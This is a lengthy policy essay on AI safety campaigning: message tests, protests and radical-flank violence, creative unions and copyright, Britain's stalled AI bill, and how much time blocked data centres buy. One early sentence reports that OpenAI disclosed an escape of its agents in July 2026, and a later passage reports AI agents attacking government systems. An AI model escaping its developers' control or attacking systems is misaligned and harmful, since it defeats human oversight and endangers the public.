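Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, ahead of those about inequality or mental health, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Safety-focused governance is meant, among other things, to prevent AI from helping people make such weapons, so the test doesn't show that warnings about catastrophe can't persuade people. A campaigner could talk about an engineered plague without mentioning extinction, and might find conservatives more receptive than usual.

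The researchers offer three explanations for why extinction fared poorly: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find a story about rapidly improving AI unrealistic, and they engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a possible counterexample because it did affect opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many viewers then remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

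That reply suggests the ranking could change. All the message tests took place before OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents in July 2026. Loss of control now has at least one real example, although it is far less vivid than Hiroshima.

### Saying you will sign and signing

Most message tests measure what people say they would do. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave people a real petition and found a very large gap between what they said they would do and what they did. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, randomly assigning them to read either a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician or, in the control group, nothing. An optimistic version of the statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, a pessimistic one warned of worse conditions and job losses, and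 a balanced one combined the two.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the pessimistic statement were also 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their view.

Participants could then choose one of three petitions on Change.org, which were also optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign, and about 3% signed. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one.

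Political statements didn't make people more willing to sign. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement cut willingness by about 3 points, and the researchers concluded that politicising AI shifts policy preferences but reduces mobilisation. This is a problem for campaigners who hope that talking about jobs will get people to protest. The pessimistic statement made people want government action, but not necessarily demand it. Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in focus groups, where people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

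Battiston and colleagues' results are a limited guide to 2026 because they ran their survey before the data-centre revolt, and none of their statements mentioned extinction or a local building. The signing rate also depends on effort. Their participants had to follow a link to another website at the end of the survey, and Social Change Lab may have made signing easier. Still, a ratio of roughly 14 intentions to one signature is good reason to distrust any ranking of messages based on intentions alone.

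### Which grievance should come first?

Campaigners have drawn opposite lessons from this. Some, including Trippenbach and colleagues, McCoy of Humans First and Sherman of the AI Risk Network, want to lead with jobs, children and local harms, and bring in catastrophe later.

Their best evidence is the message tests, in which extinction ranked at or near the bottom in two countries. They can also point out that the inside route hasn't proved very secure, since President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which contained reporting duties that safety specialists wanted. McCoy told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law.

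The people who turn out to support AI safety are also unrepresentative of the public. Transformer describes the March 2026 crowd outside Anthropic's office as mostly men and nearly all white, while Seismic's 2025 survey found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men. A movement that started with the concerns women already have might grow faster.

The other group doubts that people who mobilise over jobs or water will ever ask for frontier safety rules. Its best evidence is a poll by the climate news site Heatmap, which Masley cites, that let people explain at any length why they opposed data centres. Very few gave a reason that is part of the case for AI safety. Consistent with this, towns have so far mostly won cancelled projects or better terms. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed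 by passionate people" who misunderstand the situation.

This group also has evidence that warnings about extinction work on a smaller audience. ControlAI, a British campaign group, used three full-time staff and a message about extinction to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to support AI safety measures publicly. A message that fails with the average voter may work on a legislator who has an hour to listen. However, legislators risk little by publicly supporting these measures until an organised industry opposes them.

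The two sides disagree mostly about whether concern transfers from one issue to another. A few signs suggest that it can. In February 2026 Senator Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and a month later he announced his moratorium bill in the name of humanity's safety. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's British branch organised a march in London that February with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms, and the two supplied equal numbers of marchers. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) called for strong safeguards before AI systems "become too powerful to regulate", an unusual demand for a climate group.

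But Sanders and these activists were already political, so their willingness to combine causes doesn't show that a homeowner worried about her well will do the same. Social Change Lab's petition might have helped settle this, but it was for AI regulation in general. Someone angry about water could sign it without wanting AI models audited.

Whether a grievance builds support for frontier safety rules probably depends on the grievance. A politician can satisfy people who are angry about water or noise with a planning rule, so Masley's fear applies fully to them. Parents worried about chatbots are harder to satisfy without rules on how companies test their models and report problems, and a frontier safety law needs similar rules. Job losses have no easy remedy, and governments might respond with retraining or benefits that don't regulate the models. If this is right, campaigners who want public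 anger to lead to frontier rules should focus on harm to children rather than data centres, even though environmental harm scored highest in the British trial.

### Marches and petitions

These causes draw crowds of different sizes, though the safety marches are growing. About 300 people joined the London march in February 2026, which PauseAI UK called the largest protest so far to focus only on the risks of AI. The San Francisco protest in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. On 17 September, about two dozen people gathered outside a technology conference in the same city (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

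*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, an Albanian-language Anadolu Agency report on the weekend's march in London, puts the number in the hundreds. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds more through the city behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. They demanded urgent regulation of AI and a halt to the expansion of data centres, so the protest combined fear of catastrophe with everyday grievances.

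By comparison, a petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. Signing a petition takes much less time than marching, so 1,800 signatures aren't equivalent to six London marches. Attendance at public meetings is a fairer comparison, and some towns have had to move hearings on data centres outdoors because the hall was too small.

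The difference in results is more striking than the difference in numbers. Residents in Pennsylvania and in Wake County got what they asked for, and none of the safety marches has. But the residents were asking a local board to refuse something within its power. The marchers wanted companies to stop developing advanced AI, which no single official or executive can grant. The San Francisco protesters accepted this and asked chief executives only to promise to pause if everyone else did. Even with 100 times as many people, they would still have needed several rival companies, and perhaps several governments, to agree.

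Petitions that get few signatures and fail to stop a data centre get little publicity, so the well-known ones tend to be those that succeeded. A safety march, though, can be worthwhile without an immediate result if it attracts journalists or recruits. The Wall Street Journal and MIT Technology Review covered the February march. Another reason for the low turnout, according to Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, is that people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

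### Hunger strikes, threats and a petrol bomb

Some activists have concluded that polite marches are too easy to ignore. In 2025 a handful of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI. Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that one-day protests put no pressure on a company, and that activists had to come every day and be annoying.

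Late that year OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. In April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had also written online about extinction. Within two days police arrested two more people over shots fired at the same house, then released them pending investigation. The two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

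Transformer quotes delighted strangers online joking about the petrol bomb and offering to contribute to bail, some under their full names. The safety groups, whose arguments the suspect had apparently absorbed, condemned him. His writings suggest that fear of extinction motivated him, but the applause seems to have come mostly from people who hate billionaires in general. This complicates the idea that talk of extinction radicalises people while those with everyday grievances stay reasonable.

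Researchers on social movements call the confrontational part of a movement its *radical flank*. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical flank can help by drawing more public attention to an issue, or hurt by damaging the whole movement's reputation, particularly if people turn violent. Her example of a helpful one is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits the group with drawing attention to insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes.

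A British experiment gives this some support. For Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, researchers collected every mainstream news article on disruptive environmental protests over two years and picked 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They showed each article to 26 people, then compared the 2,573 people who had read one with 649 who hadn't. Reading about a disruptive protest made the environment more salient to people. Because the researchers used real articles, including hostile coverage, the result is more convincing than one from invented stories.

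The result can't be applied to a petrol bomb attack, because the experiment covered disruption by environmental campaigners, and Rogers treats violence as the case most likely to backfire. Environmentalists also had a large moderate wing ready to use the extra attention, while AI safety has few moderates, some of whom would rather have no movement at all. Radicals also pose a practical risk to these moderates. When recordings surfaced of Sherman saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with him little more than two weeks after hiring him. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want AI shut down.

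Transformer argues that organising makes violence less likely because it gives angry people something else to do, and that decades of climate activism have not led to a wave of attacks on oil executives. That is a fair point about movements as a whole, but the suspect in the Altman case allegedly turned to violence even though he had reportedly posted 34 messages in the forum of PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law.

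## What creative workers' campaigns did for and against safety rules

Writers, actors, musicians and artists can put pressure on companies in ways that the safety marchers can't, because many belong to unions that can strike and others own copyrights they can sue over. Since 2023 they have gone on strike and sued, mostly to demand that companies ask before using their work, credit and pay them, and copy their faces and voices only with permission.

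A frontier developer could meet all of creative workers' demands by licensing every book and song in its training data, crediting and paying the authors, and never imitating a performer without consent. Its next model would still be just as able to help someone make a pathogen, and just as hard to control. Creative workers would get a larger share of the money made from AI, which may well be fair, but the risk of severe harm would hardly change.

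Two of creative workers' demands have some bearing on safety. The first is that developers license the work they train on. If enough people refused, developers would have less data or much higher costs, and might slow down. The second is that developers disclose what they trained on, because authors can't charge for copying they don't know about. Most respondents to the British consultation on copyright and AI supported disclosure, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An official with the power to search training data for pirated novels could presumably search it for weapons research too.

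### What the unions won from the studios

Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023, and its actors joined them in July. According to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*, the writers' deal required studios to disclose any AI-generated material they gave a writer and barred them from forcing writers to use AI tools. Michigan Public (2023) reported that 99% of the writers voting approved the deal. The actors' deal, reached that November, required consent and pay for digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a real performer's voice or body.

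SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has since negotiated minimum pay for replicas in advertising. An advertiser that uses a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person must pay at least 1.5 times the usual session fee for each commercial, according to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025). The advertiser needs further written consent to change the replica's hair colour or voice, unless the original agreement already covered the change.

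Both unions signed new four-year contracts with the studios in 2026. The writers kept their 2023 protections and gained one modest addition, according to a summary by their union, the WGA. A studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the union in writing. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including pay for writers, but the new rule does not guarantee them any.

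The actors got more in their 2026 contract. They were worried about *synthetic performers*, characters that AI generates without copying any one person. Woodbridge and O'Hare recount that in September 2025 a company called Particle6 presented one, Tilly Norwood, at the Zurich Film Festival and announced that talent agencies were discussing whether to represent her. In the contract, producers state that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The contract also bars producers from using replicas to replace actors who are on strike.

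The two sides never defined "significant additional value", but TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that a producer must show an advantage over both a union performer and a digital replica of one. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human would have earned for the part. Members ratified the contract with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily.

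These terms are tougher than many AI laws. A producer has to justify a new use of AI, and getting it wrong may cost more than the producer saved. A similar clause requiring a developer to justify releasing a model would bear directly on safety. But these contracts bind studios, which mostly use AI tools made by other companies, so they count as unrelated under the three-way test.

### Lawsuits and likeness laws

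Copyright lawsuits have reached frontier developers. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Judge William Alsup had ruled that June that training a model on books was *fair use*, a defence in American law that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but did not require changes to its models.

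Anthropic's settlement was a huge sum for authors, but only about a thousandth of the $1.5 trillion valuation the company later expected. Judge Alsup had also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them, so a developer could avoid the same trouble by buying one copy of each book. That is a very small obstacle to training a frontier model, so the settlement counts as unrelated to safety rules.

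The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. Such an order could affect safety indirectly by setting a frontier developer back by months. The delay would last only until the company had retrained on data it was allowed to use, which would be easiest for the richest developers.

American judges have disagreed about how strong these claims are. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, decided a similar case in Meta's favour but suggested that authors with better evidence of harm to their sales would often win. The UK government reported that the number of lawsuits had grown by March 2026, particularly in the United States.

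Likeness laws have been easier to pass. In March 2024 Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from AI imitation. California passed two laws that September, one on contracts with living performers and one on replicas of dead ones. The British government is considering a new right over digital replicas. These laws could also help people who aren't famous, since criminals clone voices to commit fraud. They don't address mass-casualty misuse or loss of control either.

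### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain is the most likely place for creative workers' campaigns to have crowded out a safety law. In July 2024 the new Labour government set out its planned laws in the King's Speech, which the monarch reads out to Parliament. It promised to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, according to the lawyer Toby Bond in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. According to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*, the bill was to make companies submit large language models to the government's AI Safety Institute for testing, which would have been a direct safety measure.

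In December 2024 the government also opened its consultation on copyright. It preferred to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The creative industries objected strongly, partly because no technical standard existed for opting out, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Unfinished works UK government kicks AI copyright reform down the road* (2026). More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest.

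The fight then moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about sharing and reusing data. Members of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, tried to require AI companies to tell copyright owners which works they had trained on, but the government refused. Parliament passed the bill without that requirement in June 2025, and in exchange ministers promised a report on AI and copyright within nine months, according to Matheson's *UK's Data Use and Access Bill passes the Lords despite AI concerns* (2025).

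That same month the Guardian reported that ministers had put off the short bill on advanced models in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright. The bill has not appeared since, and ministers have kept changing their reasons for its absence.

| When | What happened to the AI bill | The reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ministers postponed it until summer at the earliest | American deregulation and fear of losing investment |
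| June 2025 | Ministers planned a broader bill instead | Copyright had to be covered too |
| May 2026 | The King's Speech left it out | A preference for reforms sector by sector |
| October 2026 | The AI minister declined to introduce one | Copyright law already blocks frontier training in Britain |
| December 2026 | The business secretary rejected one | Britain might lose access to the newest models |

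Copyright is the reason in two of the five rows. The June 2025 delay fits displacement best, and there is a plausible mechanism. The Lords had just shown they would attach copyright rules to a bill about something else. A short bill on AI models would have been an even better target for such rules, so ministers had reason to expect the same fight.

The February delay counts against this explanation, because it came before ministers tied the bill to copyright. City AM's three Labour sources pointed to Washington and to American technology firms. The government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month.

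The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 is harder to interpret. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, lists bills on cybersecurity, health data, police reform and digital identity, so Parliament had room for technology bills. DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) describes the government as choosing to put AI rules into sector reforms. But the copyright dispute was also unresolved. In March the government had dropped its opt-out proposal and said it would not change copyright law until it was confident in the reforms, so there was no agreement on copyright on which to base a combined bill.

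In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used copyright law to argue against a safety law. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier model. He therefore saw no need for "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

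According to Breese, John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told the publication Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

Copyright law also can't protect people in Britain from the dangers of models trained abroad, because they can still use them. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator but dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) notes that British courts may struggle to hear challenges to training done entirely abroad. According to the think tank Onward's *Permission to Learn*, even British firms train their models abroad because of the copyright rules.

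The campaigners successfully defended the existing copyright law, and a minister, Narayan, then cited that law as a reason not to regulate frontier models. This hurt safety, though probably only a little, since Narayan had other reasons to avoid a bill.

Two months later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a different reason. He told the BBC that Britain could lose its access to frontier models if it passed a law, and that testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials feared the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American tools if there were a new regulator.

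Reynolds added that rules are useless without anyone to regulate. Google DeepMind is based in London, so Britain has at least one frontier developer to regulate. The Labour MP Liam Byrne argued that Parliament could also set terms for any AI sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it.

Worry about catastrophe persisted in British politics. The head of the intelligence service MI6 called for testing before release to become the norm, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that British legislators were seeking a ban on superintelligent AI. In October, the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It would be a direct safety measure if Parliament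 passes it and ministers use it.

The short bill probably lost its best chance in 2025 because of the copyright fight. However, fear of upsetting American companies had already delayed the bill and seems to be the main reason it hasn't come back.

### Telling displacement from coincidence

Government papers from the first half of 2025 would be the best evidence of whether the creative campaign displaced the bill. It did if officials had a finished draft and a place for it in the parliamentary timetable, and ministers withdrew it after the Lords' amendments. If the bill never had a place, or if advisers had already told ministers to wait for Washington, the timing was a coincidence. The papers could also show that ministers used copyright as a respectable excuse for a decision they had made on other grounds.

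Other governments provide a rougher test. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both copyright and safety. Developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. California passed separate laws, one on disclosing training data in September 2024 and a safety law, SB 53, a year later.

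A copyright dispute therefore doesn't have to stop a safety law, whether a legislature handles them together or separately. But the EU has a much larger market than Britain, and California is home to several frontier developers, so neither had as much reason as Britain to fear losing access to models. These cases don't show whether a copyright dispute could decide the outcome when a government already has that fear.

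If the British government settles the copyright question and still produces no bill on frontier models, it will be much harder to blame musicians for the lack of one.

### When Hollywood supported a safety law

The best example of creative workers helping safety is from California in 2024, when SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, the bill on severe harm from large AI models. More than 125 actors, directors and other Hollywood figures, including J.J. Abrams, Jane Fonda and Shonda Rhimes, signed an open letter supporting it. They argued that the bill would protect everyone, not just artists.

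The bill offered creative workers nothing on pay or the use of their likeness, so their support is decent evidence that concern can spread from one AI issue to another. Campaigners who want to start with everyday grievances need concern to spread this way. But signing a letter takes little effort, and the signers were already used to political causes.

On 17 September Newsom visited SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to sign the two likeness laws. Twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047. Having given the union what its members needed most, he could disappoint it on safety with little risk, because actors were not going to strike over model testing. The veto doesn't prove that the likeness laws reduced the pressure on him to sign the bill, since he had his own objections to it and faced heavy lobbying against it. But the sequence shows that a politician can easily satisfy creative workers without regulating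 frontier models.

Well-known artists have continued to support safety campaigns as individuals. In October 2025 the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The organised campaigns have mostly focused on copyright. In January 2026 almost 800 creators signed a declaration that included the line "Stealing our work is not innovation". Woodbridge and O'Hare count the declaration among the fights over who sets the rules for creative work.

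Creative workers and safety advocates have worked together best when one measure threatened both. The proposed federal ban on state AI rules endangered Tennessee's likeness law along with every state's safety laws, so Tennessee musicians had their own reason to oppose it, whether or not they worried about rogue AI. Such alliances end when the threat does, and they are better at protecting existing laws than at writing new ones.

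### Does contempt for AI weaken support for safety rules?

Artists often dismiss AI output as "slop", and it isn't always clear what they mean. Some think AI can't do the work. Others think it does the work badly by an artist's standards but well enough for an employer who wants to save money. The second group can easily believe that AI is powerful.

The unions clearly take AI's abilities seriously. Actors wouldn't need a clause to stop replicas from replacing strikers if replicas couldn't do the job. When SAG-AFTRA responded to Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character, it said she was "not an actor" and described her as the product of a computer program trained on the work of real performers. That denies her the status of an actor, but a union could say the same of a character that was about to take someone's part.

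Disbelief is a bigger problem among critics who see superintelligence as marketing. To them, a law meant to prevent loss of control over AI may seem to promote the companies it regulates, because it credits their products with implausible power.

Sceptics could still support some of the same rules for different reasons. Breese mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that could have escalated into warfare. Someone who thinks AI is unreliable has good reason to want independent testing before an army or a hospital depends on it. Disbelief should therefore weaken support for a pause in AI development more than support for audits and incident reports. But an audit designed for sceptics might check whether a model makes mistakes without checking whether it can carry out a cyberattack.

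It is also getting harder to believe that AI doesn't work. Constantin reports that the AI Security Institute found two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, and by October there were reports of AI agents attacking government systems in Australia, Canada and the United States. But an illustrator who has lost a commission to an ugly AI-generated picture may not follow cybersecurity news, and has good reason to keep judging AI by the pictures it makes.

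Nobody appears to have published a survey of creative workers that covers both how capable they think AI is and whether they want rules for frontier models. Such a survey would show whether workers who doubt AI's abilities support rules less than equally angry colleagues who think it works. An easier first step would be to compare the signatories of the 2024 letter about SB 1047 with those of the 2026 declaration about stolen work. A large overlap would suggest that the same people can campaign for both causes, though a missing name might only mean that nobody asked that person to sign.

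## Judging whether blocked data centres make AI safer

People who live near a proposed data centre have a power that writers and actors lack, because the builder needs approval from several public bodies and local voters elect many of their members. By one count, opponents blocked or delayed projects worth more than $350 billion in 2025 and the first half of 2026. Such opposition could make AI safer if the industry lost enough computing power to slow down, or if officials made safety rules a condition of building.

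### How residents stop a project

A refusal to allow a data centre usually starts with zoning, the local rules on what owners may build on their land. If the land is zoned for farms or homes, the builder must ask for rezoning. In November 2026 voters in Wilmington, Ohio, turned down four proposals to rezone residential land for industry, as Williams reported in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (2026).

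A rezoned site still needs electricity, water and often state environmental permits. Each application gives opponents another hearing to attend or another decision to challenge in court. In July 2026 Quality Technology Services abandoned a long-planned 2,100-acre project near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia after protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global.

Some officials who want more time now pass a moratorium before anyone has proposed a data centre in their area. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) gives several examples. Superior, Wisconsin, paused data centres for a year after Google proposed one across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, also had no specific proposal, but it cited its limited water supply and passed a moratorium through 2031, which is long enough to be close to a ban.

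Voters can also take the decision away from officials. In Grove City, Ohio, they passed a measure that requires voter approval for certain large developments, including any that cover more than 50 acres, need at least 20 megawatts of electricity or use 500,000 gallons of water a day. In states that allow recall elections, opponents who don't want to wait for the next election can petition to remove a council member who backs a project. A part-time council member has little reason to risk a recall for a company based elsewhere.

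In November, voters decided 40 of 41 local measures against data centres. Williams, citing Ballotpedia's count, reports that they passed 27 measures restricting or opposing the centres and defeated 13 that would have helped them. The 27 include five complete bans, 12 partial ones and three six-month moratoria in Maine. Newsweek's Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five outright bans in Ohio alone, where Williams counts three, so they probably classify partial bans differently. Some of the measures were advisory, so officials can ignore them. According to Mahoney, more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so most weren't started by politicians looking for a popular cause.

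### How much they have stopped

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a tracker funded by the research company 10a Labs. Rogelberg reports that it counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) puts the tracker's 2025 total for blocked or delayed projects at $156 billion. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) adds at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March. In the next quarter the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The total may have fallen because builders had learned to avoid hostile places, or just because the first quarter included some unusually large projects.

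These totals make opposition look more effective than it is, because they combine projects that opponents stopped with projects they slowed. An earlier report from the same tracker counted them separately, with $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years, according to the consultancy Exponent (2025).

Some of the delayed projects would have been late even without local opposition. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of 140 data centres planned for completion in 2026 to be late. The causes were local opposition, limited power and a shortage of grid equipment. In February, Sightline's database listed only nine cancelled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

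Meanwhile, the industry kept building data centres. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* reports, using the property firm CBRE's figures for the first half of 2026, that capacity in the main North American markets grew by 33.7% in a year to 10,903 megawatts. A record 7,481 megawatts more were under construction.

Statewide bans have mostly failed. By July, lawmakers in 14 states other than New York had considered bills to ban or delay new data centres, according to S&P Global. Six of those bills had failed, and a governor had vetoed another.

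New York's order is narrower than its reputation suggests. ECOS, the association of state environmental agencies, confirms the 50-megawatt threshold, but the one-year limit that Axios reported is less certain, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no deadline in the order, which lasts until a state department finishes its environmental study. The order doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit may be able to go ahead. It also exempts facilities used mainly for research, and an AI company's lawyers might argue that training a model qualifies.

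The New York legislature's own moratorium would apply to data centres above 20 megawatts, according to the State Senate. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the bill was still on its way to the governor in early December. The law firm Hodgson Russ expected Governor Hochul to veto it.

A less famous order in Texas may matter more to AI companies than New York's. Data Center Watch mentions that Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused grid connections across the state and ordered an audit. Texas, unlike New York, is among the five states with the most data centres, so a long pause there would probably cost the industry more.

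### Are the complaints about bills and water right?

Gallup reported in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre built in their area. Hochul named the usual objections when she signed her order, saying that progress shouldn't bring higher utility bills, water shortages or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

The evidence that data centres have raised electricity bills is weaker than most opponents assume. Garimella cites two studies and concludes that there is no good evidence of a significant price increase through 2024. In some places, data centres lowered prices. This can happen because much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a large new customer that pays its share leaves less for everyone else to pay.

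But the evidence stops in 2024, and the building boom has continued since. A grid with spare capacity can serve a new data centre cheaply, but a full one needs new power stations and lines, and regulators then decide who pays for them. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident whom Rogelberg quotes, feared that the utility's customers would pay instead of the developer. Studies of bills up to 2024 can't show whether she is right, and the answer will vary from state to state.

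Water is even more of a local question, because a data centre's use depends on its cooling system and location. The 500,000 gallons a day in Grove City's rule is about what 1,700 American households use, at 300 gallons each. A large city could supply that without much trouble, but a rural county with a strained supply might not. So Masley can be right that critics exaggerate the industry's national water use even if officials in Independence County are right to worry.

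Vasundhara Kaul, a researcher at Purdue University, told Matt Grossmann for *Data center expansion and the AI backlash* (2026) that counties with larger non-white populations have more data centres, even after allowing for population, available land, existing environmental conditions and state tax policy. This correlation doesn't show that builders choose places because of who lives there, but it suggests that a project rejected by a well-organised suburb might move to a county with a larger non-white population.

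All of these complaints would apply equally to a data centre that stored photographs. If the complaints make AI safer, it will be because the industry ends up with less compute.

### How much time does a lost data centre buy?

AI developers improve their models partly by using more compute and partly by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. *Effective compute* is the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows *g*-fold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows *a*-fold, effective compute grows by a factor of *g* × *a*.

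Now suppose that opponents permanently remove a share *f* of the compute that developers would otherwise have had. Developers then have only 1 − *f* of the effective compute they expected, and they must wait for growth to make up the difference. The wait is

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln(*g* × *a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth in compute, a reasonable round number is *g* = 3, since the research group Epoch AI has estimated that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. For algorithms, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, so *a* = 6. Setting *a* = 1 shows how long it would take to recover through compute alone.

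| Share of compute lost | Delay if algorithms improve sixfold a year | Delay if only compute grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 day | about 3 days |
| 5% | about 6 days | about 17 days |
| 20% | about 4 weeks | about 11 weeks |
| 50% | about 3 months | about 7.5 months |

The growth rate of compute, *g*, hardly affects the delays in the middle column. With 20% lost, the delay is about five weeks if *g* is halved and about three if it is doubled.

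Losing 20% of all compute would take far more opposition than there is now. If compute triples in a year, two-thirds of the new total is new capacity, so opponents would have to stop 30% of that year's planned additions, and builders would have to replace none of it. Sightline's low estimate for late projects in 2026 was also 30%, but that covered every cause of delay, and most of those projects should still open. So I think four weeks is a generous estimate of the delay from a year of current opposition. At these growth rates, Narayanan's estimate of 5 to 10 hours for a one-year ban in a single state corresponds to losing about 0.2% to 0.3% of compute.

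If opponents did this every year, compute would grow 2.4-fold a year instead of threefold, and after three years AI would be about three months behind where it would otherwise have been.

### What could make the delay shorter or longer

The formula assumes that the lost capacity is never replaced. If builders replaced half of it elsewhere, a 20% loss would become 10% and the delay would shrink to about two weeks. But moving takes time, and a company that loses a site can't easily rent an empty building nearby. CBRE found that only 1.4% of capacity in the main markets was vacant and that customers had already leased 80.4% of what was under construction.

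The same shortage might protect frontier developers. They can outbid most other customers for scarce capacity, and can take compute from less important work before they cut a big training run. Some of the loss would then fall on smaller companies and university researchers, including those who study AI safety. For frontier training, *f* could be much smaller than the overall figure.

The delay would also come late, because a project opponents stop in 2026 might not have opened for another year or two. Stopping it would not affect the models companies are training today.

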